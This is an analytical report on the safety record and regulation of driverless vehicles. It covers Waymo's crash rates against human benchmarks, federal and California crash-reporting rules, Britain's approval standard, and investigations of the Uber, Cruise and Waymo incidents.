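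Empty miles still reduce the safety benefit to a city. Suppose a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, roughly Waymo's pattern in California, and each passenger would otherwise have driven the same trip. The fleet then drives two miles for each mile it replaces, so an 82% reduction per mile becomes about 64% per trip. The loss is smaller if the passenger would have taken a human-driven taxi, which also runs empty part of the time. If the passenger would have walked, the car adds a new risk to other people.

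### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are another source of evidence, and they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues, from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared Waymo's liability claims with those expected from human drivers. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, where human drivers would have had about 78 and 26, a reduction of 88% and 92%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the human figures in Swiss Re's earlier study, of 3.8 million miles, were adjusted by zip code.

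A liability claim usually means that somebody holds the driver or company responsible, so claims come closer to measuring fault than crash reports do. The researchers also compared Waymo with recent human-driven cars, whose automatic braking and other features prevent some crashes. Waymo's reductions were still 86% and 90%, so its advantage does not come mainly from having newer cars.

The injury result has a wide interval, from about 72% to 99%, because it rests on two claims. Injury claims can also arrive long after the crash, and minor damage might never lead to a claim if the company pays for it directly. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American association of insurers, thinks insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they can price automated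 miles differently.

### New software and rare deaths

Waymo's totals combine every version of its software since 2020, though this matters less because most of the miles are recent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in its four original cities by the end of 2025, and the hub puts the total there at about 263 million six months later. An average over several years can still hide a month with an unusually high crash rate.

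At that pace, the fleet drove about 3.5 million miles a week and would have had about 2.4 injury crashes a week. If an update doubled the rate, the expected number would rise to nearly five, but about one week in ten would have five or more by chance even without any change. Over four weeks, the expected number would rise from about 10 to 19, and a regulator would usually notice. Someone who looks at recent crashes separately from earlier ones can therefore detect a serious deterioration in a large fleet within about a month, but would need years to detect it in a fleet a hundredth of the size.

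Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, even over 271 million miles. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements, or about one per 45 million miles, so they would have had about six over the same distance. Waymo counts three crashes in its "serious injury or death" group, so at most three were fatal, and three against six would be compatible with no improvement. Waymo therefore publishes no separate death rate. The large reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but a driving system could in principle prevent ordinary crashes and still make unusual fatal mistakes.

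### Other companies

Crash rates differ widely between driverless fleets, so Waymo's results do not show that driverless cars in general are safer. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise's had 58.6 during its pilot and 63.9 in commercial service. Human Uber drivers had 15.5, but the comparison is weak because companies and drivers report different kinds of crashes. The comparison between Waymo and Cruise is more reliable because both reported under the same rules, though they did not drive the same streets at the same hours.

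Waymo and Cruise both ran Level 4 robotaxis without human drivers in the same city, but a regulator would have made a serious mistake by approving Cruise because of Waymo's record.

Outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for most other American companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The study found 10 Zoox crashes serious enough to report to the police, for example, but whether that is a good or a terrible record depends on how far its cars drove. Jang's method covers such companies, and driverless cars still seldom hit the vehicle ahead when Waymo is excluded. But the ratio of 0.14 then has an interval from 0 to 0.45, and it does not measure how often the cars crash.

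Tesla had logged 380,000 driverless miles by late July 2026, according to the news site Electrek, as cited by 快科技. Human drivers would have had between one and two police-reported crashes over that distance. Even if Tesla's robotaxis had no crashes, their true crash rate could be almost twice the human one, so these miles were too few to show that the robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

Baidu's fleet in China is large enough for a meaningful comparison. The company said in 2025 that it averaged roughly one airbag deployment per 10 million kilometers, or about 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate per million miles is 0.05 counting only airbags in its own vehicles and 0.29 counting those in any vehicle, so the comparison depends on which airbags are counted. A fair judgment of Baidu would also require the rate for human drivers in the same Chinese districts.

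The evidence therefore supports treating companies separately. California could reasonably let Waymo expand on city streets with less preliminary testing than a newcomer, because Waymo's injury crashes were between 65% and 90% below the benchmark in all five of its cities. This consistency suggests Waymo would also do well in another American city. It is weaker evidence for London, where road layouts differ and traffic drives on the left, and it does not support another company's application.

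### Average drivers and careful ones

The Waymo figures that British ministers cited for their "careful and competent" standard come from the 56.7-million-mile study and the insurance study. *Automated vehicles* concludes from them that current fleets do better than an average driver. This is good evidence that automated vehicles can meet one aim of the 2024 Act, making Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The other aim, matching careful and competent drivers, is harder to test.

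The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding. In a hypothetical example where these drivers crash ten times as often per mile as careful ones and drive 5% of all miles, a careful driver's crash rate is 69% of the average. If they drive 20% of all miles, it is 36%.

| Share of miles by dangerous drivers | Careful driver's rate, as a share of the average | Waymo compared with a careful driver |
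|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.69 | 54% fewer crashes (41% to 64%) |
| 20% | 0.36 | 12% fewer crashes (31% fewer to 13% more) |

The same 68% reduction can therefore mean that Waymo is far better than a careful driver or about equal to one. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many miles impaired and distracted people drive, and where. Waymo says those figures are not readily available, so it compares its system with an attentive driver only in simulation. In the small simulated set described earlier, its system prevented somewhat more crashes than the model of an attentive driver.

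Over the distance Waymo drove in the IIHS study, human drivers would have hit the vehicle ahead about 22 times in two-vehicle crashes, while Waymo did so twice. Rear-end crashes are a typical result of inattention, so Waymo's cars at least avoid most of the mistakes that separate careless drivers from careful ones, though a careful human might do equally well.

Crash rates also do not measure everything the British test requires. A car that blocks a junction or drives through a red light without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count, but it would still fail to drive as a careful and competent person does.

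Some British respondents objected that a human standard is too low, and the same objection has come up in the United States. Streetsblog USA (2026), which campaigns for safer streets, reported the IIHS results under a headline that called the human bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues also warn that beating human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe". The objection is a good reason to keep asking for improvement after approval, but a weaker reason to keep a fleet with Waymo's record off the road, because the people who would otherwise be driving crash more.

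### Could Britain set a number?

Ministers refused a numerical target mainly because British pilots were small, and a rough calculation supports that reason. Suppose a pilot has 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, or 3.65 million miles a year in total. At the American rate of about 1.5 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have between five and six crashes over that distance. A fleet as good as Waymo's might have one. Even then, the 95% interval for its crash rate would just include the human rate. If a fleet were only half as dangerous as human drivers, the pilot would have no realistic chance of showing that it was safer.

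With 500 such cars, the human drivers' total would be about 27 a year, and a year's data would usually be enough to show that a fleet had halved the risk. The argument about size is therefore sound for the first pilots but not indefinitely, and ministers themselves limit it to the short to medium term. They could announce now the mileage at which they will start to judge each operator against a crash rate, so that companies know in advance what records to keep.

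Insurance claims might allow an earlier start, and would avoid the faults in some police forces' data. At the rate in the Swiss Re study, human drivers would generate about 11 property claims over the pilot's 3.65 million miles. A fleet like Waymo's would generate one or two, and a total of only one would be enough to show that its rate was less than half the human rate. British claim rates may differ, and property damage is only a rough guide to injuries. Such a target could identify a very good or very bad fleet after a year, but not a modest improvement.

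Ministers point out that a crash rate, even for a large fleet, would come too late to inform the first authorization. The government could use the rate to decide whether an operator may add cars or must withdraw them, as long as it obtains data on both crashes and miles driven.

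## What companies must report and publish

Researchers could compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers because federal rules required the company to report its crashes and Waymo chose to publish how many miles its cars had driven. Reporting rules largely determine what outsiders can learn about a company's fleet once it is on the road.

### The federal order on crash reports

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order binds only the companies it names, which by May 2026 numbered 106 and included carmakers such as Ford, truck developers such as Aurora and suppliers such as Nvidia. These companies must report certain crashes on public roads if an ADS or a Level 2 driver assistance system was on at any time in the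 30 seconds before the crash. The table gives the deadlines in the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| What happened | ADS | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Five days | Five days |
| A truck towed a vehicle away | Five days | No report |
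| Damage probably over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, even if it has not verified the facts. A company that reports late or falsely can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

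This version took effect on 16 June 2025 and eased several reporting requirements. Companies now have five days to report a death instead of one (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). They no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, or repeat what another company has already reported. Researchers lost the most data on the crashes in the last row of the table, which are minor collisions in which another vehicle hits an automated car.

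The Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) wants those reports back because a car that brakes for no reason is likely to get hit from behind. It cites a 2021 study in which other vehicles struck automated ones from behind at five times the national rate. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had fewer such crashes than human drivers, but they counted only crashes serious enough to report to the police. Both findings could be right if odd braking mostly causes light bumps, but the 2025 amendment removed some of the reports that could show whether it does. Virginia may be overestimating the loss, because companies must still report a bump that costs more than $1,000. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, complains that even a small bump can easily cost that much on a car full of sensors.

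The order remains in force in December 2026 because its reporting duty lasts three years from 24 April 2025. However, nobody has to answer a federal request for information unless the White House budget office has approved it, and the last approval dated from March 2023 and ran for three years. NHTSA asked the office to reinstate it in a notice of 26 May, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Companies were still filing reports that month, but a company contesting a fine might cite the lapse in approval. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The law firm Honigman, in *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, expected the proposal in November 2025, but NHTSA still described it as planned six months later.

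### What the counts include

Companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles in the 12 months to June 2026, according to the California State Assembly. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. California had 1,352 crashes over those five years, Arizona 435 and Texas 237, and no other state had as many as 100. Companies file many more reports about driver assistance, about 3,700 a year by NHTSA's estimate.

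A large share of the automated vehicle crashes therefore happened in the last year. But Waymo drove more than a third of all its driverless miles in its four original cities in the first half of 2026, so its crashes would have risen even if its driving had improved. The federal totals don't include miles driven, and the reporting threshold changed in June 2025, so the totals cannot show whether automated cars are crashing more or less often per mile.

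The totals also mix very different events. IIHS (2026) told NHTSA that its researchers had to discard 25% of the records they examined because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no crash. They set aside 78% of the rest as too minor to compare with police reports, which left about 17% of the original records usable. Some narratives included only the phrase "minor damage", which seemed to mean a scratched bumper in some cases and something like a broken rear windshield in others.

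The 30-second window is one reason why the records include human driving. The carmakers' alliance would cut it to five seconds, as in the UN rule on driver assistance. Some window is clearly necessary, since in October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of a rounding error shutting down its ADS. A five-second window would have covered that crash, but not one in which a confused driver took over and crashed eight seconds later. NHTSA kept the 30 seconds for this reason. IIHS has a better solution to the problem of human driving, which is to add a field for the level of automation in use immediately before impact.

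### Crashes the maker never hears about

Companies can report only the crashes they know about. Robotaxi operators own and monitor their cars, so they hardly ever miss a serious crash. Carmakers that offer driver assistance sell their cars to the public and may learn of a crash late or never. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organization, describes two fatal crashes that involved Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of the first from a social media post two weeks later, and of the second when federal investigators called a month after the crash.

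Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles remotely to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA answers that its definition of notice already covers information from any source, but this doesn't address the complaint, because the definition doesn't require companies to look. On its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, where it publishes the data, NHTSA acknowledges that a maker with good remote data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers. A carmaker that collects less data can therefore look safer.

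The carmakers' alliance thinks the definition is already too wide. Its members must check every crash they hear of, and from 2018 to 2022 they received an average of about 18,000 injury and damage claims a year under an older reporting rule. The alliance fairly objects that NHTSA's cost estimate counts only the reports companies file, not the work of checking crashes. It also wants to end reporting for driver assistance, arguing that consumer complaints and the older rule are enough. The Ford crashes are evidence against this, because for weeks even Ford had not learned of them through the usual channels.

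### Trade secrets

A company may ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a crash report as confidential business information: the version of the system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. The agency keeps them secret until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid. It also removes the day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number to protect privacy.

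These gaps make the public record much harder to use. The Virginia Department of Transportation points out that other fields often refer the reader to the narrative, so redacting the narrative removes their information too. Without the date and place, the state cannot match reports with police records to check whether a company left out crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records of deaths involving Tesla's driver assistance.

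Tesla argued in 2025, when The Washington Post was suing for the withheld information, that competitors could use it to count the crashes for each version of its software and judge how well each version worked. This is probably true, but buyers and safety researchers would also want to know how well each version worked. Waymo had a stronger case in 2022, when a California court stopped the DMV from releasing parts of Waymo's permit application. An application describes how a system handles difficult situations, which a rival could copy, whereas a crash report mostly describes what happened on a public street. IIHS asks why NHTSA's reports hide road names when other federal crash databases include them.

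NHTSA says federal law forbids it from sharing confidential material with anyone else, including state governments. Virginia suggested that states could receive full reports under the restrictions that already protect its driver records. German law allows more sharing. Operators of driverless cars must store data such as position, speed and when the system was on. The Federal Motor Transport Authority may collect this data and share the non-personal part with universities and public authorities for research.

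### Why the federal order does not ask for miles

IIHS wants companies to report their miles every month by location. Virginia wants the same from commercial fleets. The carmakers' alliance complains that the data are of little use without mileage, but it does not ask NHTSA to collect mileage. The alliance wants a single national database and a ban on separate state and local reporting.

In May 2026, NHTSA refused to require companies to report mileage under its crash-reporting order. It said the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it opens an investigation. It also cited the extra work for companies.

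Reporting mileage would add little work. NHTSA allows two hours for a crash report and expects 67 companies to report on automated driving systems. If each also spent two hours a month on its mileage, that would add about 1,600 hours a year, or 8%, to the 19,208 hours the order already takes. Virginia adds that commercial operators track their miles anyway. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit research organization, has shown that even carmakers can supply usable figures. It pooled mileage from several manufacturers, some of it sent by the cars and some recorded at dealer visits, and got results on driver assistance that agreed with earlier studies.

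The point about investigations is weak too, because mileage helps to decide which company to investigate. Four crashes in a month may be unremarkable for a fleet of 1,000 cars but alarming for a fleet of ten. The refusal may also make it harder for NHTSA to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Virginia warns that if the federal reports are too thin, more states will write their own rules, as California has done.

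### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, California made companies file a yearly count of disengagements during testing. A disengagement happened when the system switched off because it detected a failure, or when the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. The reports also included test miles, so journalists ranked the companies by the ratio of the two.

Disengagement rates can mislead, as the 2019 figures show. Waymo reported 110 disengagements in about 1.45 million miles, or one per 13,200 miles. Baidu reported six in 108,300 miles, or one per 18,050, and appeared to have overtaken Waymo. A year earlier, Baidu had reported one per 206 miles. Software rarely improves nearly 90-fold in a year, so Baidu had probably changed where it drove or which takeovers it counted. Six events are also too few to rank the companies, because Baidu's true rate could plausibly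 have been anywhere from one per 8,300 miles to one per 49,000, which includes Waymo's rate.

Even with more data, the ranking would have been unreliable because each company decided which takeovers were necessary for safety. A cautious test driver who took over early made the company look worse, and a company could improve its score by driving on empty suburban roads. Commercial driving did not count, so the reports left out most of Waymo's miles.

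In April 2026 the California DMV abolished its disengagement reports, saying they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had lobbied for the change. The reports included precautionary and routine takeovers, which reflect how a company manages its tests more than how well its software drives. They had some value for tracking one company over several years if its methods stayed the same, but few readers used them that way.

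### What California asks for now

The new rules replace the single count with four kinds of data.

The most useful report is probably the one on vehicle immobilizations, since the DMV used to learn of these from social media and the news. In 2023 San Francisco's transport authority complained of stops that lasted from minutes to hours. It said the 911 calls it knew of probably covered a fraction of the stops, because most came late at night when few people were around to notice. A company must now report how long the car blocked the lane, the speed limit there and what staff tried before someone moved it. It must also say whether the car obstructed an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks or was one of several that stopped at the same time.

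Companies with testing permits must report hard braking in autonomous mode on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. An event counts if the car slows at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph). The company must also identify the object that set off the braking, which helps distinguish good driving, such as stopping for a child, from a fault, such as braking for a shadow. The fixed threshold keeps companies from deciding for themselves which events to include, the problem that made disengagement counts unreliable. The rule does not apply to commercial service or to the many city streets with a 25 mph limit.

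Companies must also report each time a test driver took over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stopped the ADS from driving reliably. A broken sensor clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a takeover counts when the equipment works and the software misjudges a gap. Regulators would most like to know about those software mistakes. The old reports included them, but they were hard to find among the routine takeovers.

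California requires companies to report their total miles, whether they are testing or carrying paying passengers, so state officials can calculate crash rates that NHTSA cannot. Crash reports must follow the federal format, and companies must keep filing them even if the federal order ends.

### Recorders in the car

Companies write these reports as summaries, and the underlying evidence is on the car. Ordinary event data recorders, which most new American cars have, save a few seconds of speed and braking data before a crash. They cannot show what an automated car detected or why it turned. California therefore requires automated vehicles to save at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision and keep it for three years. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a separate log of when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency maneuver. This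 log can show whether the human or the car was driving, which a court will often need to know.

Access to vehicle data depends on who requests it. In the United States, the data in an event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order. A robotaxi's owner is usually the company under investigation. After a notice of noncompliance, the California DMV may request video, the car's speed and distance from other objects, and its braking and steering commands, but the public has no such right. In Britain, respondents quoted in *Automated vehicles* wanted insurers to have incident data so they could settle claims fairly.

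### Britain's annual report

Britain's 2024 Act will also require the government itself to report. The minister must monitor how authorized vehicles perform, assess whether they meet the safety principles, and publish a report every year. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify safety information, which is a stronger deterrent than NHTSA's fines. The first report is some way off because no vehicle has been authorized yet.

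The Act does not specify which figures the report must contain, and the report's value will depend on them. A single crash rate for all companies could hide one operator's bad record behind a larger operator's good one, so the report should cover each company separately. Yearly publication is also too slow to catch a faulty software update, which could show up in a large fleet's data within about a month. Several respondents to the government's call for evidence wanted companies to report every incident, however minor. They suspected that companies would otherwise leave out small ones, on purpose or because the system did not detect them. One suggested a national database of incidents and near misses.

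### Which problems reach a regulator

Crash reports work well for finding a defect that keeps causing the same kind of crash. By May 2026 NHTSA had identified 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving cars run by Avride, a robotaxi developer, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes cars that changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and hit objects sticking out into the lane. The worst injury was minor. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in August Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles because it could change lanes without yielding.

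NHTSA could see this pattern without knowing Avride's mileage. Avride replied that it was having fewer incidents per mile over time, but outsiders could not check this because the order does not require companies to report mileage.

Events without a crash leave much less trace.

| Event | Federal order | California's 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi stops in a live lane until staff drive it away | Not reported | Reported |
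| A robotaxi blocks a live lane for ten minutes, then drives on by itself | Not reported | Not reported as an immobilization |
| A test car brakes hard for a shadow on a 45 mph road | Not reported | Reported |
| A commercial robotaxi does the same | Not reported | Not reported |
| A robotaxi passes within inches of a cyclist without braking | Not reported | Not reported |

The second row could leave out most of the stops in an event like San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved. Most of these stops might not count as immobilizations because the cars eventually drove on. A simple time limit, such as five minutes in a live lane, would capture them.

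Fire crews have the same problem with cars that get in their way without touching anything. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator said there was a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles and that companies must deal with it quickly, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The agency's crash reports could not have shown that pattern, so NHTSA must have learned of it from other sources, such as complaints and the press.

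NHTSA declined to collect data on near misses because of the burden on companies. A better objection is that a count without a fixed definition would repeat the failure of the disengagement reports. A regulator could avoid this by following the example of California's braking rule and defining a near miss by numbers, such as passing a cyclist with less than a meter to spare at more than 30 km/h. The car's software could count such events automatically because it already estimates those distances to drive.

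## Incidents and the rules that followed

A crash report to NHTSA gives the time, the damage and perhaps a short narrative. To learn why a car drove as it did, investigators have to examine its logs and question the people who built and supervised it. Few crashes are investigated this closely. Regulators have made new rules in response to some of those crashes and done very little about others.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

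On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own ADS, and a safety driver was at the wheel. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

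| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | None, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

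Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily toward the car's lane.

The ADS detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in that situation, because the company worried about false alarms, and not to warn the safety driver during the wait. After that second, the ADS would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car began to slow gently and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, it would have hit her at about 20 mph if it had braked as hard as the road allowed when the emergency began, with 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take hold. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests.

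The design relied on the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one in the fall of 2017. It filmed its safety drivers but seldom checked the footage, although it had already caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

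Uber later replayed the crash in simulation with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. This shows that Uber fixed the fault that killed Herzberg, but it provides little evidence about faults that had not yet caused a crash.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, published guidance that July asking developers how they will deal with tired or inattentive safety drivers. State officials told investigators that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance. The NTSB went further, recommending that Arizona require a detailed application and have experts review it, and that NHTSA make its safety self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. The self-assessments are still voluntary, and Arizona still accepts a company's written statement without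 examining how its cars drive.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against the signal when a human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what the Cruise car did from two reports the company commissioned, one by a law firm and one by engineering consultants.

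The Cruise car had tracked the woman since before she stepped into the road. It sped up while she was crossing its lane because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. About five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the other car were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. When she landed in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead, immediate braking would have avoided contact. The car sent its braking command half a second later, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

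The car then stopped for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had misread the collision as a side impact and started a pullover maneuver, meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition out of traffic. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped only because her body made a wheel slip. Otherwise it might have gone on for 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving.

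The hit-and-run driver started the crash, but the second movement was entirely the Cruise car's own. The consultants accepted that an attentive human would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on. Cruise staff called the sequence an "insane hypothetical", but something similar has since happened in Dallas. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that, according to police, a car hit a man in August 2026 and knocked him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane.

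Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move aside quickly because of public anger about robotaxis blocking streets. This is plausible, though there is no direct evidence for it. The possibility matters for any rule against obstruction, because moving out of the way is normally good, but a car that has just hit somebody should stay still until a person has checked the situation.

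### What Cruise told the authorities

The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, mostly covers what happened after the crash. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car for the whole crash, and the company's leaders spent the night trying to correct them. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging. Cruise met several authorities that day, planning to play a 45-second video and let officials ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Journalists saw a clip that left out the dragging.

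Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA that afternoon and out of an update ten days after the crash. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, after learning of the dragging from another agency. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars. It never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

The law firm found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead. It pointed out that city officials had seen the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise, and that NHTSA received a copy the same day. But the firm was working for Cruise and its owner and did not interview the regulators. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes a 2024 agreement in which the company accepted responsibility for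 a charge of giving NHTSA a false record to impede or influence its investigation. A company may have many reasons to settle, and the copy of the video does count in Cruise's favor. The second report is harder to excuse, since Cruise had had more than a week to correct the first.

The Cruise case is strong evidence of an incentive to conceal, because the company's leaders feared the headlines and controlled the evidence. It does not show how many other crash reports leave out the worst part. People inside Cruise knew the facts before it filed its report, so haste does not explain the omission, and the longer deadline that NHTSA now allows would not have helped. A better safeguard would be to send the regulator the car's sensor data with the report, so that it does not have to rely on the company's account.

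California changed its permit rules in 2026. The DMV can now restrict a fleet without shutting it down. It also requires companies to describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, which gives officials a chance to ask what a car does after a collision.

### School buses and a recall that did not hold

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Texas officials then counted at least 19 such violations in the new school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

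Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its arm.

When a faulty airbag is recalled, owners have to bring their cars to a dealer, and many never do. Waymo, by contrast, owns its cars and had already updated the software in all of them by the time it filed the recall report. The update was quick, but the filing mostly recorded a repair that nobody outside the company had tested.

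The problem continued after the repair. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, also records that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

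That morning, the ADS correctly paused, but a human agent gave it the wrong answer. Changing the driving software alone would not prevent the agent's mistake. Waymo might need to train its agents differently, show them better images, or program its cars to stay stopped when the cameras clearly show a bus with flashing lights, whatever the agent replies.

Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether a recall had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

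That timing proves the fix was incomplete, but the fix may still have helped. Waymo's mileage grew so fast in 2026 that its cars must have met many more buses after the update than before it. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), claims that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. He also pointed out that none of the incidents involved a collision. He may be right on both counts, and the five other vehicles in Austin show that people break this law too. But his comparison is hard to judge without knowing how many buses Waymo cars and human drivers each encountered.

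Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars drove through closed-off construction zones, decided on 8 June 2026 to recall the software, began installing the update on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026). In November, the California DMV barred its cars from the state's freeways after further incidents in construction zones.

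NHTSA could also require a long run of correct encounters with stopped school buses on the new software before it treats a software recall as finished. A fleet of Waymo's size could collect those encounters quickly, and officials could independently check the company's count using the cameras that many buses carry. The run should be much longer than the 300 encounters that might be enough for a test before launch, because even one failure in 100 is far too many when children are crossing a road.

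### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's investigation.

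School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that Waymo said the child "suddenly entered the roadway". Waymo also said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

This defense compares the car with a reference driver in the same place at the same speed, and by that comparison the car did well. NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been going that fast, given the school, the hour and the children around. Driving 2 mph slower would have prevented the collision. Braking at a given strength over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, which here was at least 17² − 6² = 253. A car going 15 mph needs to lose only 15² = 225, so it would have stopped before reaching the child, and no federal report would have recorded the near miss.

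One such case does not show that Waymo's cars generally drive too fast near schools. To judge that, a regulator would need the cars' speeds on many school mornings, which Waymo has in its logs. NHTSA can ask for those speeds because its investigation covers the system's intended behavior in school zones.

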